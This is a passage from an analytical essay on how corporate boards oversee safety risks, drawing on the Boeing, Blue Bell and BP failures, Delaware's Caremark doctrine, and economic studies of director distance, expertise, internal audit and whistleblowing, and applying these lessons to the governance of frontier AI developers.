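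Muilenburg's assurances were like the uncheckable claims in Crawford and Sobel's model, and the board should have put little weight on them. It could have asked Boeing's chief engineer or an outside expert. Information was slow to reach Muilenburg too. He began receiving detailed weekly reports from engineers' safety meetings only in late 2019, and he later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet after the first crash.

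The board set up a committee on aircraft policies and processes in April 2019. The committee held eighteen fact-finding sessions with experts from inside and outside the company. Its members had access to this work, but most of them made little use of it, and at more than half of the sessions the only director present was the committee's chairman, a retired admiral.

Arthur Collins, a Boeing director, had also served on the board of Medtronic, where he began every meeting with product quality and safety, before anyone discussed money. He recommended that Boeing's board devote a whole meeting to quality, but only after the second crash.

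Outsiders would have had trouble learning any of this from the board. David Calhoun, then the lead director, told newspapers that the directors had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. Zurn, relying on the complaint and the company's documents, described these statements as false.

### The Caremark duty

Shareholders of Blue Bell and Boeing sued under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. They can breach this duty either by completely failing to set up any system for getting information about a risk, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a red flag (a clear sign of trouble).

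Either way, the shareholders must show bad faith. Zurn explains that bad faith means the directors knew they were not doing their job, so inattention isn't enough. According to *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Akin Gump, Delaware companies can excuse their directors from personal liability for careless decisions but not for bad faith.

Before a court will consider whether the directors acted in bad faith, shareholders must also establish that they can sue on the company's behalf. The claim belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to bring it. To sue without the board's consent, shareholders must set out specific facts suggesting that a majority of the directors could not decide fairly, perhaps because they might be liable themselves. Judges have called the Caremark claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to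 win. Strine's opinion cites several failed suits, which show how little can protect a board from liability.

| Suit | What went wrong | What the board had | Did the suit survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) | A bank's staff broke money-laundering rules, and it paid $50 million | Approved policies, staff assigned to compliance, periodic reports | No |
| *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007) | Managers backdated stock options | An audit committee, from which managers hid the practice | No |
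| *Citigroup* (2009) | Billions in losses on subprime mortgages | Procedures and controls for monitoring risk | No |
| *General Motors* (2015) | Customers died or suffered injuries, and the company paid fines | A system for reporting risk to the board | No |
| *City of Birmingham v. Good* (2017) | Regulatory trouble over coal ash ponds | Officers' reports on the problems and the response | No |
| *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) | Listeria in ice cream | No committee, schedule or reporting rule for food safety | Yes |
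| *Boeing* (2021) | Two air crashes | Five committees, none of them responsible for aircraft safety | Yes |

In most of the failed suits, the directors had relied on a system for getting information from management. Delaware's protection for directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports therefore matters a lot in practice. It can protect them even when managers deliberately hide a problem from them, as in the backdating case.

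The Supreme Court rejected the Blue Bell directors' plausible defence, which the lower court had accepted. The company had a sanitation manual, regulators inspected the plants, an outside firm audited them, and managers regularly told the board about operations. The lower court took the shareholder's complaint to be that these controls had not worked well, which is no basis for a Caremark claim. The Supreme Court reasoned that the controls served management, and none of them required anyone to tell the board about food safety. Strine pointed out that managers touch on operations at every board meeting of every company, so if that were enough to satisfy the Caremark duty, the duty would mean nothing.

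For a company that made only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the board had to try to set up a board-level system for monitoring it. Strine gave as examples a committee responsible for the risk, a rule that management must report on it regularly, and outside monitors, auditors or consultants used by the board itself. Directors otherwise have wide discretion over the system's design. Zurn applied the same test to aircraft safety at Boeing and found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. They alleged that the directors had no such system before the first crash and then ignored the red flag that the crash raised.

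Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much these rulings changed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stresses the unusual facts of the Blue Bell case and how hard such claims remain. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the later ruling in a series of Court of Chancery rulings that directors may be personally liable after a product safety disaster. According to *Director Oversight of AI Requires Strong Processes and Good-Faith Engagement*, a guide by another law firm, MoFo, a 2024 ruling concerning TransUnion indicates that directors who set up reporting and then don't follow up may still be exposed to liability if the failure reflects bad faith.

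A frontier AI developer that sells little besides access to its models resembles Blue Bell more than a bank, so a Delaware court would probably regard the safety of those models as mission critical. Akin Gump adds that AI has no settled rules, like those for financial audits, that directors can measure themselves against. Directors should also keep good minutes. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) highlights Zurn's view that a court may reasonably infer that helpful evidence doesn't exist if it is missing from the documents a company hands over.

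The doctrine is a weak safeguard against disaster, though. Courts look at whether the board tried to set up a reporting system, so a board can pass even if its system reports the wrong things. BP is a British company, but if its board had faced this test, it would very likely have passed the first part, because it had a committee and annual reports on safety. It would have failed the second part only if directors had knowingly ignored red flags in those reports, and BP's figures were unlikely to contain any. A cautious lawyer might even prefer a system that seldom reports bad news, since directors must act on the warnings they receive. The doctrine also covers only losses to the company and its shareholders, so injury to anyone else counts only to the extent that it costs the company money.

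### What the failures have in common

At each company, managers decided which safety information to give the directors. The directors could have made that decision themselves, as they did for financial information. Boeing's audit committee reviewed the company's top risks every year, but these reviews concentrated on production and finance. Blue Bell's board did not expect anyone to report test results to it.

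The three companies needed different kinds of contact. At Blue Bell, a standing order to send every listeria result to each director would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. At Boeing, a link between the Safety Review Board and a committee of directors would have given engineers a way to raise their concerns with the directors, who would also have needed someone to explain why a single sensor mattered. BP's case was harder because its refineries did not record everything, and the figures they did report were difficult to interpret without training in process safety. Its board needed people who could inspect the plants on its behalf.

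More contact with operations would have helped less in two cases. Between the crashes, Boeing's directors had been told of the danger and chose to wait. Blue Bell's directors failed to make management accept a decision when their chief executive threatened to leave.

All of this evidence comes from companies where something went badly wrong, which limits what it can prove. If 90% of all boards rely on management for their safety information, and this makes no difference to safety, then about 90% of the boards in disaster inquiries will have relied on it too. Hindsight adds to the problem, because a large company has worried engineers every year and investigators pick out the ones whose fears came true. Boeing's directors might have received a hundred warnings as serious as the one about the sensor, most of them groundless, and it's unclear whether they would have noticed the right one.

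Nobody holds an inquiry into a remote board that did well. The directors of the Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, governed fur traders in North America by letter from London, and the company lasted more than three centuries. Finding out whether distance itself makes boards worse would require comparing near and distant boards across many companies, including those where nothing went wrong.

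## Do distance and technical expertise change how well directors oversee?

Economists have compared nearby boards with distant ones, and expert directors with non-experts, mostly at large American companies. These comparisons can easily mislead, because companies choose directors to suit their needs. If companies with complicated work are more likely than simpler ones to appoint experts who live nearby, and also get into more trouble, the nearby experts will appear to cause the trouble.

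Some studies use an event, such as a new airline route or a new law, that changed a board's access or membership for reasons unrelated to the company's performance, so their results are evidence of cause and effect. Most of the other results are correlations, and a correlation between distant directors and misconduct could simply mean that badly run companies prefer distant directors.

### What distance destroys

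Hard information, such as a share price or the number of aircraft a factory delivered last month, keeps its meaning when someone writes it down and sends it to a stranger, while soft information loses most of its meaning. An engineer can put her doubts about a sensor into an email, but a director who has never met her can't tell how good she is, whether she worries about everything, or whether her colleagues went quiet when she raised the problem. Much of what Fama and Jensen called specific information, the detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on, is soft.

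Distance mainly deprives directors of soft information, the kind that is hard to put into numbers. Boeing's directors could follow aircraft deliveries closely from another city, but none of the internal complaints about the 737 MAX reached them.

At an AI developer, the share of attacks that a model's safeguards blocked is hard information, while the testers' feeling that they would have found more holes with another week is soft. A board can turn some soft information into hard information, for instance by asking each tester to estimate, before a release, the chance that someone will break the safeguards within a month. The directors could then compare the estimates across releases and check them against what happened, though they still wouldn't know the reasons behind them.

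### Shorter flights

The best evidence that in-person contact matters comes from venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies and then supervise and advise them, often as board members. Companies with good investors tend to do well, but perhaps only because those investors pick companies that would have done well anyway. To separate the effect of supervision from the effect of selection, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, studied what happened when a new airline route made it easier for investors to visit companies they had already backed.

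One of their examples is Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City with an investor in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Until Delta introduced a direct flight in 1988, the quickest way to fly between Boston and Salt Lake City was through Chicago. Suppose Anesta's patents then rose from four a year to six, while patents at companies without a new route rose from four to five (these numbers are invented). The effect of the route would be one patent a year, the difference between the two increases.

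A boom in Salt Lake City could still have produced both the flight and the patents. Systemed, another drug company in the city, provides a comparison because its New York investor had direct flights all along. If Systemed's patents had also jumped in 1988, the new route would not be the likely cause. Bernstein and colleagues controlled for such local changes in every metropolitan area and year, for both the investor's location and the company's.

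The data cover 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006. New routes shortened the round trip for 1,131 pairs of investor and company by an average of 126 minutes. After a new route, companies produced 3.1% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8% more often. The chance that a company would go public in a given year rose by about one percentage point.

Several details make the result more believable. The gains did not begin before the flights did, and most came one to two years later. They came mainly from routes used by lead investors, who do most of the supervising, rather than routes used by investors who mostly supply money. The result also held for routes created by airline mergers or new hubs, which no start-up could have lobbied for.

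The weakest point is that Bernstein and colleagues relied on a survey of venture investors from the researchers' own universities and never observed a visit. Of the 2,109 investors surveyed, 306 replied. Among those, 86% agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at companies in person, and 80% agreed that they help investors understand the main problems a company faces. The smallest share, 72%, agreed that a direct flight would improve communication with the company, probably because investors could already phone and email. This fits the idea that visits provide something that calls and emails don't.

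The gains are modest, but an investor who visited a company six times a year, the median in the survey, would save less than 13 hours annually. It's harder to say how much an outside director would gain from the same hours. The investors in the survey typically looked after five companies and spent almost half their working time monitoring and helping them, which few outside directors could match. The investors could also give useful advice, and that alone could explain the extra patents, even if they learned no more about what was going wrong at the start-ups. The data stop in 2006, before video calls became routine, so visiting in person may matter less now.

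### Directors who live abroad

Directors in other countries face much longer journeys. In *Globalizing the Boardroom* (a 2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2012), Masulis, Wang and Xie studied independent directors based outside the United States. Their sample was companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American listed companies, from 1998 to 2006. About 13% of the boards in a given year had at least one such director.

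Foreign directors missed more meetings. In a given year, 4.7% of them attended fewer than 75% of meetings, which American companies must disclose, compared with 1.9% of domestic directors. After adjusting for differences between companies and directors, Masulis and colleagues estimated that foreign directors were almost three times as likely to attend fewer than 75%. They quote a recruiter's estimate that flying from London to New York for six or seven board meetings takes at least 18 days a year. In eight-hour days, that is more than half the time public-company directors in Spencer Stuart's survey reported spending on all their board work, which leaves little time for reading, let alone visiting a laboratory.

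Attendance alone is weak evidence about oversight, so the results on accounting are more interesting. Among companies that had to correct their published accounts, Masulis and colleagues separated honest errors from intentional misreporting, which they identified mainly by mentions of fraud or by official or internal investigations. Foreign directors made no clear difference to misreporting as a whole. But having one on the board was associated with about one percentage point more intentional misreporting, against a base rate of about 3% a year. The increase was 1.4 points if the foreign director sat on the audit committee. Companies with foreign directors also paid their chief executives about 10% more and were less likely to dismiss them for poor performance.

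Of the outcomes these studies measured, intentional misreporting is probably the closest to the problem at an AI developer, because managers know something and keep it from the people who are supposed to check. In the published abstract of *Globalizing the boardroom*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2012) say only that foreign directors "are associated with" more misreporting, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. There are at least three possible explanations for this correlation. Distance may have kept directors from noticing the misreporting. They may have been unfamiliar with American accounting rules, which would matter wherever they lived. Or a chief executive who wanted weak supervision may have looked for directors who would find it hard to attend meetings, a possibility Masulis and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that when a foreign director often missed meetings, domestic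 directors on the same board tended to miss them as well. They present this as a sign that nobody made up for the absent director, but it could equally mean that some boards were lax for reasons unrelated to distance.

Foreign directors were not useless. When a company bought another business in its foreign director's home region, its shares did about 2% better on the news. *The Brain Gain of Corporate Boards* helps to separate knowledge of other countries from distance. Some Chinese provinces changed their policies to attract people with foreign experience, at different times, which gave local companies a larger pool of such people to appoint. When people with foreign experience joined a board, the company's market value and productivity rose, and its profits followed. Most of these directors worked in the area. They brought what a foreign director knows without the travel, and the results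 were good, which makes distance a more plausible culprit in the American data. (China's companies and courts differ from America's in so many ways that this is only a hint.)

### Tougher on the numbers

Distance varies within a country too. Economists compared the home addresses of more than 4,000 directors with the locations of their companies' headquarters, and found that boards had more local outside directors when there was more to learn about the company. When fewer outside directors lived nearby, boards' decisions to dismiss chief executives followed the share price more closely, and boards relied more on share-linked pay.

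*Gender and Geography in the Boardroom* (Alam, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses similar data to reinterpret an earlier finding that boards with more women were harder on chief executives. Most of that difference disappears once distance is accounted for. According to the paper's conclusion, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Do female board members matter?* (2019), gender-diverse boards are tougher because their members live further away and so rely more on hard information such as share prices.

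This supports the view that distance helps directors to be objective. A director who doesn't socialize with the chief executive may find it easier to fire him. But a board that is willing to fire a chief executive doesn't necessarily know enough to judge when it should. Suppose that two companies' shares fall by 30%, one because its chief executive made a terrible decision and the other because the price of oil rose. A director who knows the business can tell the two cases apart, while one who mostly watches the share price will be inclined to fire both chief executives.

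The results also conflict with the findings on foreign directors, who were associated with chief executives being less likely to lose their jobs when performance was poor. Perhaps a director in another American city lacks soft information but still studies the numbers and attends meetings, while some overseas directors do neither. Or the companies that appoint foreign directors may differ in other ways. Neither set of results comes from a study design that could show which explanation is right.

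The hard information that an AI developer's board usually relies on contains very little about rare accidents. A weakness in a model's safeguards will not lower the share price until someone outside the company knows about it, and a privately held developer has no daily share price to watch. Share-linked pay could make matters worse, because it rewards a chief executive for releasing a profitable model long before anyone finds out whether the release was safe. A remote board could ask for hard information about safety instead, but its oversight would then depend heavily on choosing the right figures. BP's board, for example, had injury rates, which are a poor measure of the risk of a major accident.

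### When learning is expensive

A director who lives near a company can still find it hard to understand. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, examined whether outside directors' effectiveness depends on how hard it is to learn about the company.

The researchers used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The act required listed companies to fill their audit committees with independent directors, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq soon required independent majorities on the whole board. Companies that already met the rules did not have to change, while the others had to add outsiders whether or not it suited them. In 2000, 36% of the companies in the sample did not meet Sarbanes-Oxley's requirements.

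In an early draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007) used financial analysts' forecasts of a company's quarterly earnings to measure how hard the company was to learn about. They counted it as hard to learn about if few analysts followed it, if the forecasts were far off, or if the analysts disagreed with each other.

On average, adding outsiders made no difference, but the effect depended on how easily they could learn about the company. A typical increase in the share of outsiders (one standard deviation) raised annual profit by 1.6% of the company's assets where learning was easy and lowered it by 2.2% where learning was hard. Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with what its assets cost, rose by 11% in the first group and fell by 17.8% in the second. These figures come from a rough draft covering 2,897 companies over ten years, and revisions may have changed them. The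 published abstract reports the same two opposite effects.

A simple model in the draft explains how both could happen. Outside directors protect shareholders from self-serving managers, but they make mistakes, and they make more when information is hard to get. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders' control of the board adds 6 − *C* to the company's value, where *C* measures how hard it is for them to learn about the company. Outsiders then help when *C* is below 6 and do harm when it is above.

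The chief executive, who influences the choice of directors, cares about the company's value but also enjoys having a board of insiders. Suppose that this is worth 2 to him. He accepts a board of outsiders only if they add more than 2, which means only if C is below 4. The new law therefore has different effects on different companies:

- If C is 3, the company already has a board of outsiders, and nothing changes.
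- If C is 5, the chief executive had kept outsiders from control although they would have added 1. The law makes him accept them, and the company gains.
- If C is 9, insiders were the better choice, and the law costs the company 3.

An AI developer's C is probably high, because its directors would have to follow work that changes from month to month and that even specialists find hard to evaluate. If so, adding independent directors and changing nothing else could make its decisions worse. In the model, lowering C can fix this. If the company with a C of 9 gave its outside directors good records and access to staff, and this brought C down to 3, the same directors would go from a net loss of 3 for the company to a net gain of 3.

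The weakest link between this evidence and AI safety is the measure of how hard it is for outsiders to get information about a company. Analysts' forecasts show how easily outsiders can predict a company's earnings, which may have little to do with how easily a director can find out about danger. An ice cream company can have predictable profits while its bacteria test results never reach the board. Sarbanes-Oxley also changed rules on auditors and disclosure at the same time, and these changes may have been a heavier burden for the companies that had to rebuild their boards. The difficulty of getting information can also change when the board does. Managers who suddenly face a board of outsiders might explain more or, as Adams and Ferreira's model implies, less.

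### Experts who know the industry

Expertise should also make learning easier. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2012), in *Industry Expertise on Corporate Boards*, used employment histories to identify independent directors who had worked in the company's own industry, at 1,528 companies from 2000 to 2009. Companies with at least one such director were worth 4.6% more. They also spent more on research and obtained more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more. The experts made no difference to how well the company's acquisitions turned out.

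Successful companies may simply attract well-known industry figures to their boards. In the version published in a journal in 2018, Faleye and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at the supply of experts nearby. As an example, they compare two chip makers. Intel, in California, had 29 other companies from its industry in the surrounding postal area, and 23.3% of its independent directors were industry experts. Texas Instruments, in Dallas, had four such neighbours and no industry experts. If location affects research only through the directors available, differences in research between places like these must come from the directors.

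That assumption is the weakest point, because Silicon Valley offers a chip company more than directors, such as engineers to hire and competitors to learn from. Faleye and colleagues reply that Texas Instruments had six subsidiaries in California, two of them within five miles of Intel's headquarters, so it could get many of the same benefits. This weakens the objection a little, though having subsidiaries in the area is not the same as having a head office there.

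The later version also contains evidence closer to oversight. Managers who are about to miss a profit target can cut research spending to reach it, and companies with industry experts on the board did this less. An expert may be able to tell a failing project from a promising one that management cancelled to raise the quarter's profit. An AI developer's directors would need a similar ability if managers cut a testing programme short to meet a release date.

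Studies disagree about whether industry experts make a board more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance. Faleye and colleagues found that boards with industry experts were less likely to dismiss a chief executive over poor profits or share returns. Wang, Xie and Zhu, in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, studied S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2007 and found that industry experts made dismissal depend more on performance. The disagreement is hard to explain because both groups studied large American companies in overlapping years. It might arise because they defined and counted experts differently, or because the S&P 500 contains only the largest companies.

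Even an agreed result could have more than one explanation. An expert director who keeps a chief executive after a bad year may understand that a risky research project was worth trying, or she may sympathise with him because she once had a similar job. Faleye and colleagues thought sympathy was unlikely, because people who have worked in an industry are too large and loose a group to inspire much loyalty, and because boards with experts did not weaken the link between pay and performance. The first argument seems weaker for frontier AI than for most industries, because few people have led the training of large models and many of them have worked together.

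Industry experience is also different from technical expertise. A former head of sales at a software company would count as an industry expert at another software company, but might be no better than a retired banker at judging a safety test. Zhu's *Two Essays on Corporate Governance* comes closer to measuring technical expertise because it studies professors who sit on boards. Companies with professors on their boards innovated more, and Zhu attributes this partly to the professors using their expertise in science, technology, engineering and mathematics to advise the chief executive about innovation. This is again evidence about advice, and it doesn't show whether those professors would notice what managers leave out.

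### Do experts favour more risk?

Some of these results suggest that expert directors might make a company less cautious. In the 2012 version of Faleye and colleagues' study, boards with industry experts gave chief executives less of their pay in cash and more in stock options. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Its holder gains as the share price rises, but once it falls below the fixed price, further drops cost him nothing. Options therefore encourage bold projects, and so does a board that forgives failure. Faleye and colleagues see both as sensible ways to encourage innovation, since most new ideas fail.

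Tolerating failure is probably right for ordinary research. A drug company that punished every failed trial would soon develop few new drugs. But a board should tolerate only failures that cost the company money and teach it something, such as a training run that produces a disappointing model. A director who has learned to be relaxed about those failures may be too relaxed about a release that lets strangers misuse a dangerous model.

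But in the journal version, research spending was associated with less volatile earnings under boards with industry experts, which suggests that the experts chose better projects, not just riskier ones. Across the S&P 1500, companies with a larger share of industry experts among their directors also tend to hold more cash, which reckless boards don't usually do, and to correct their accounts less often.

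None of this rules out that experts accept more risks of rare, severe accidents, because taking such risks can look like skill for a long time. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of earning a company 10 and a 1% chance of an accident that costs it 500. The company gains 4.9 on average (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500), so a director who understands the odds and thinks only of shareholders should approve it. If the accident would also cost other people 1,000, everyone together loses 5.1 on average. If she approves one such project every year, the chance of ten years without an accident is about 90% (0.99^10), and an economist who compared companies over those years would probably conclude that her expertise made the company more valuable.

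A fair test has to include the years when the accidents happen. Banks before and during the 2008 financial crisis are the obvious case, since loans that seemed shrewd in 2006 could look very different two years later. But share prices and profits would reflect only the damage to the banks themselves. A director's goals seem to matter as much as her knowledge. An expert who counts harm to outsiders would reject the project above, and she would be better at spotting it than a director who doesn't understand the odds.

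### From profits to disasters

Most of these studies measure outcomes that are common and that companies have to report. Those two features make it possible for economists to study these outcomes, but also make the outcomes imperfect stand-ins for an AI developer's technical risks.

| Study | What it measured | Closest counterpart at an AI developer | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
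| Bernstein and colleagues | Patents, citations, companies going public | The quality of research | Visits may have helped investors to advise, not to find problems |
| Masulis and colleagues | Missed meetings, intentional misreporting, pay | Managers who hide a bad test result | Accounts have fixed rules, and outside auditors check them |
| Duchin and colleagues | Profit and market value | The quality of the board's business decisions | Harm to the public hardly affects either figure until it costs the company money |
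| Faleye and colleagues | Market value, research, dismissals | Whether directors back good research and judge the chief executive fairly | A career in the industry doesn't mean that someone can judge a safety test |

Measuring disasters directly would not work much better. Suppose a remote board doubles the yearly risk of a disaster from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. A researcher who followed 1,500 companies for nine years, half of them with remote boards, would expect about 7 disasters at the companies with near boards and about 14 at those with remote boards. Chance alone often moves the gap between two such counts by four or five, so the researcher would have about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Ten frontier AI developers would most likely have no disasters over the same nine years, whatever their boards were like. A finding that distance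 had no effect on disasters would therefore be very weak evidence.

The findings about how directors learn probably apply to AI developers better than the numbers do. Long journeys take up directors' limited time whatever the company makes, and an engineer's doubts are no easier to put in a board paper at an AI laboratory than at a factory. Frontier AI may be a more extreme case, because so much of the relevant knowledge is new and few people have had time to turn it into standard measures.

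Most of the studies examine distance and expertise separately, so they don't show how much a director's expertise can make up for living far away, or how much frequent visits can make up for knowing little about the technology.

Researchers could learn more from events that are common enough to count. An AI developer could record how many days pass before a director hears about a serious test result, or how often outside testers find a problem that staff already knew about but the board did not. Even a single company would produce dozens of such events a year, and it could compare the results from before and after it gave directors better access.

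## Can access to staff and independent checks replace presence?

An outside director with about 300 hours a year for the whole company can't spend many of them in a laboratory, but she can learn about the work through other people. The board might meet privately with the head of safety, commission audits, open a confidential line for staff, visit occasionally, hear from outside evaluators or hire its own analysts. Each method depends on people supplying information that others usually have a chance to block.

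| Channel | Who supplies the information | Who can block it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private meetings with the head of safety | One senior manager | The chief executive, if he sets her pay and can dismiss her | Whatever her own staff have not told her |
| Internal audit | Auditors on the company's payroll | Whoever approves their plan, budget and access | Dangers that no written procedure covers |
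| Confidential reports | Any employee who decides to speak | Managers who frighten staff, and whoever sorts the reports | Problems that nobody has noticed or that everyone has got used to |
| Site visits | The staff on duty that day | Managers who choose the date and the people | Everything that happens on other days |
| External evaluators | Testers from outside | The company, which provides the model and sets the time allowed | Changes after the test, and most of what happens inside the company |
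| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who work among the staff | The company, through the agreed scope and its power to redact | Anything outside the scope |
| Analysts employed by the board | People whom only the board can dismiss | Managers who control the records and staff time | Whatever the analysts don't know to ask for |

### A head of safety with real standing

With little effort, a board can meet the head of safety without the chief executive present and ask whether anyone pressed her to soften a result. How frankly she answers will depend partly on what she could lose by being frank.

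Banks provide some evidence on whether the standing of such a person matters. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 of the largest listed American banking groups between 1995 and 2010. Traders and executives can earn bonuses for years on bets that occasionally produce enormous losses, and a strong risk officer might restrain them. Ellul and Yerramilli scored each bank on an index that combined six facts:

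- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

The researchers measured the risk of large losses by the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days, about 13 days a year. The typical fall was 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, the fall in the following year was 5.4% to 13.2% smaller, which would reduce the typical fall to between 4.4% and 4.1%. The larger estimate comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain it. Banks that had scored well before the financial crisis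 also had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008.

A change in leaders' attitude to risk could still explain part of the result, because leaders who become nervous might promote the bank's risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes were unlikely to explain the whole result, though they concede that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

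Appointing a risk officer was not enough. Every bank in the sample had one by 2008, the worst year of the crisis, but over the whole period the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases. Banks also didn't seem to learn much from trouble. Those hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their controls afterwards any more than other banks did.

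For an AI developer, this is a reason to make the head of safety a senior executive. It is much weaker evidence for private meetings, because the index doesn't record whether a risk officer ever spoke to a director. Banks with fewer directors from the financial industry tended to have stronger risk controls, which Ellul and Yerramilli interpret as one making up for the other. This is encouraging for boards without technical members.

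### Internal audit and ethics boards

The head of safety is part of management, and her own team's work needs checking too. Under the three lines of defence, a scheme common in banking, internal audit does that checking. At an AI developer, the first line would be the engineers who build a model's safeguards, and their managers. The second would be a safety team that sets the rules and tests the safeguards. Internal audit, the third, would check and then tell the board whether the safety team ran the tests that company policy requires, whether anyone altered the results, and whether a product manager could release the model anyway.

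Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies this scheme to AI companies and argues that frontier developers need an internal audit team. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier argue that part-time directors need an "independent ally" inside the company, and that internal audit can be one.

Audits may be of little help to a board if they focus on whether the required systems exist, as BP's safety audits did. An auditor at an AI developer could similarly confirm that every model had a signed safety report without being able to tell whether the tests in it were any good. The audit team would need at least a few people who could run the tests themselves, but such people are expensive and mostly work for the teams they would be auditing.

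Schuett and colleagues also consider adding an ethics board, a separate group that promotes ethical conduct at the company. It could review releases, commission outside tests and report its findings to the directors' risk committee. They expect it to add little to risk reviews where internal audit already works well, and they warn that other teams might check less carefully, assuming the ethics board was doing it. They also doubt that part-time members would have enough time or the particular expertise for such reviews, and directors have the same shortages.

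A company can also ignore its ethics board. Schuett and colleagues recount that Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, announced plans in 2022 for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which effectively ended the board after three years of work. Google shut down an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following objections to some of its members, so the council had no time to raise any concerns.

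### When an employee wants to warn the board

Confidential reporting can reveal problems that nobody planned to look for, whereas auditors and ethics boards look at what someone has decided to examine. Schuett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw, but whose research lead is determined to release the model and threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. They suggest that an ethics board could take the engineer's report and pass it to the directors' risk committee. Since the ethics board's members would be part of the company or under contract to it, the engineer could describe a dangerous technique to them without making it public.

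The engineer has more legal protection than before, at least in California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The employee is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports, even if she turns out to be wrong.

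The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but a billing engineer who came across evidence of such a risk might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. The act also lists who an employee may report to: the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't name outside directors. A court might decide that a board has authority over everyone in the company, but a tester can't be sure of that before emailing a director.

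SB 53 does give directors information by a slower route. Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with a director accused of wrongdoing in it. This is a gain, because management can't lawfully keep the reports from the whole board. But if reports arrive evenly through the quarter and the company shares them at the end, the average report is more than six weeks old when a director sees it, which would be too late if it concerned a release planned for ten days after it was made.

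Employees of listed companies have had a more direct way to raise accounting complaints for over two decades. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires audit committees to set up their own procedures for receiving these complaints anonymously. A board safety committee could do the same for technical complaints without a new law.

None of this helps if staff are too frightened to use it. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but current employees who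 believe Balesni may be afraid even if he is wrong. SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include private evaluators.

Anonymity protects staff only partly, because if only five people saw a test result, a report about it must have come from one of them. A director could avoid this problem by choosing a few testers at random each quarter and talking to all of them, so nobody would stand out for having talked to her. They might still say little, but they wouldn't have to volunteer.

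### Visits that made things worse

Directors could also observe the work themselves. Hospitals have tried something similar with senior managers, and Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested it with an unusually strong design. They recruited 92 randomly selected American hospitals and randomly assigned 24 of them to an 18-month programme of visits, which 20 completed. The chief executive and other senior managers each spent 30 minutes to two hours watching work in an area such as intensive care. They also held a meeting where staff could raise safety concerns, agreed with the area's manager what to do, and told staff what had changed.

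Tucker and Singer compared 56 areas that took part with 138 similar areas in the other hospitals. Nurses rated, on a five-point scale, whether quality and safety were improving. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the programme lowered the rating by 0.17 points relative to the areas without visits. The effect is small, but hospitals had widely adopted such visits in the belief that they helped.

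The ratings may have depended on whether managers solved the problems staff raised. At one hospital, nurses complained that the medication room was too small for two people to work in. Managers moved it to a larger room, and the rating on that ward rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In another hospital's emergency department, the manager spent an entire safety meeting asking staff to rank their problems. Nobody solved any of them, and the rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0. A safety officer at a third hospital said that raising people's awareness of problems and then not resolving them caused resentment.

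Ratings improved more in areas where easy problems made up a larger share of those solved, and in areas that more often made a senior manager responsible for getting problems fixed. An area where 60% of the solved problems were easy improved by about 0.3 points more than one where 30% were. A difference of 30 percentage points in the share of problems assigned to a senior manager went with a difference of about 0.24 points in improvement. Solving the most serious problems made no clear difference. This evidence is much weaker than the main comparison, because Tucker and Singer did not assign these approaches at random and only 24 areas had ranked their problems.

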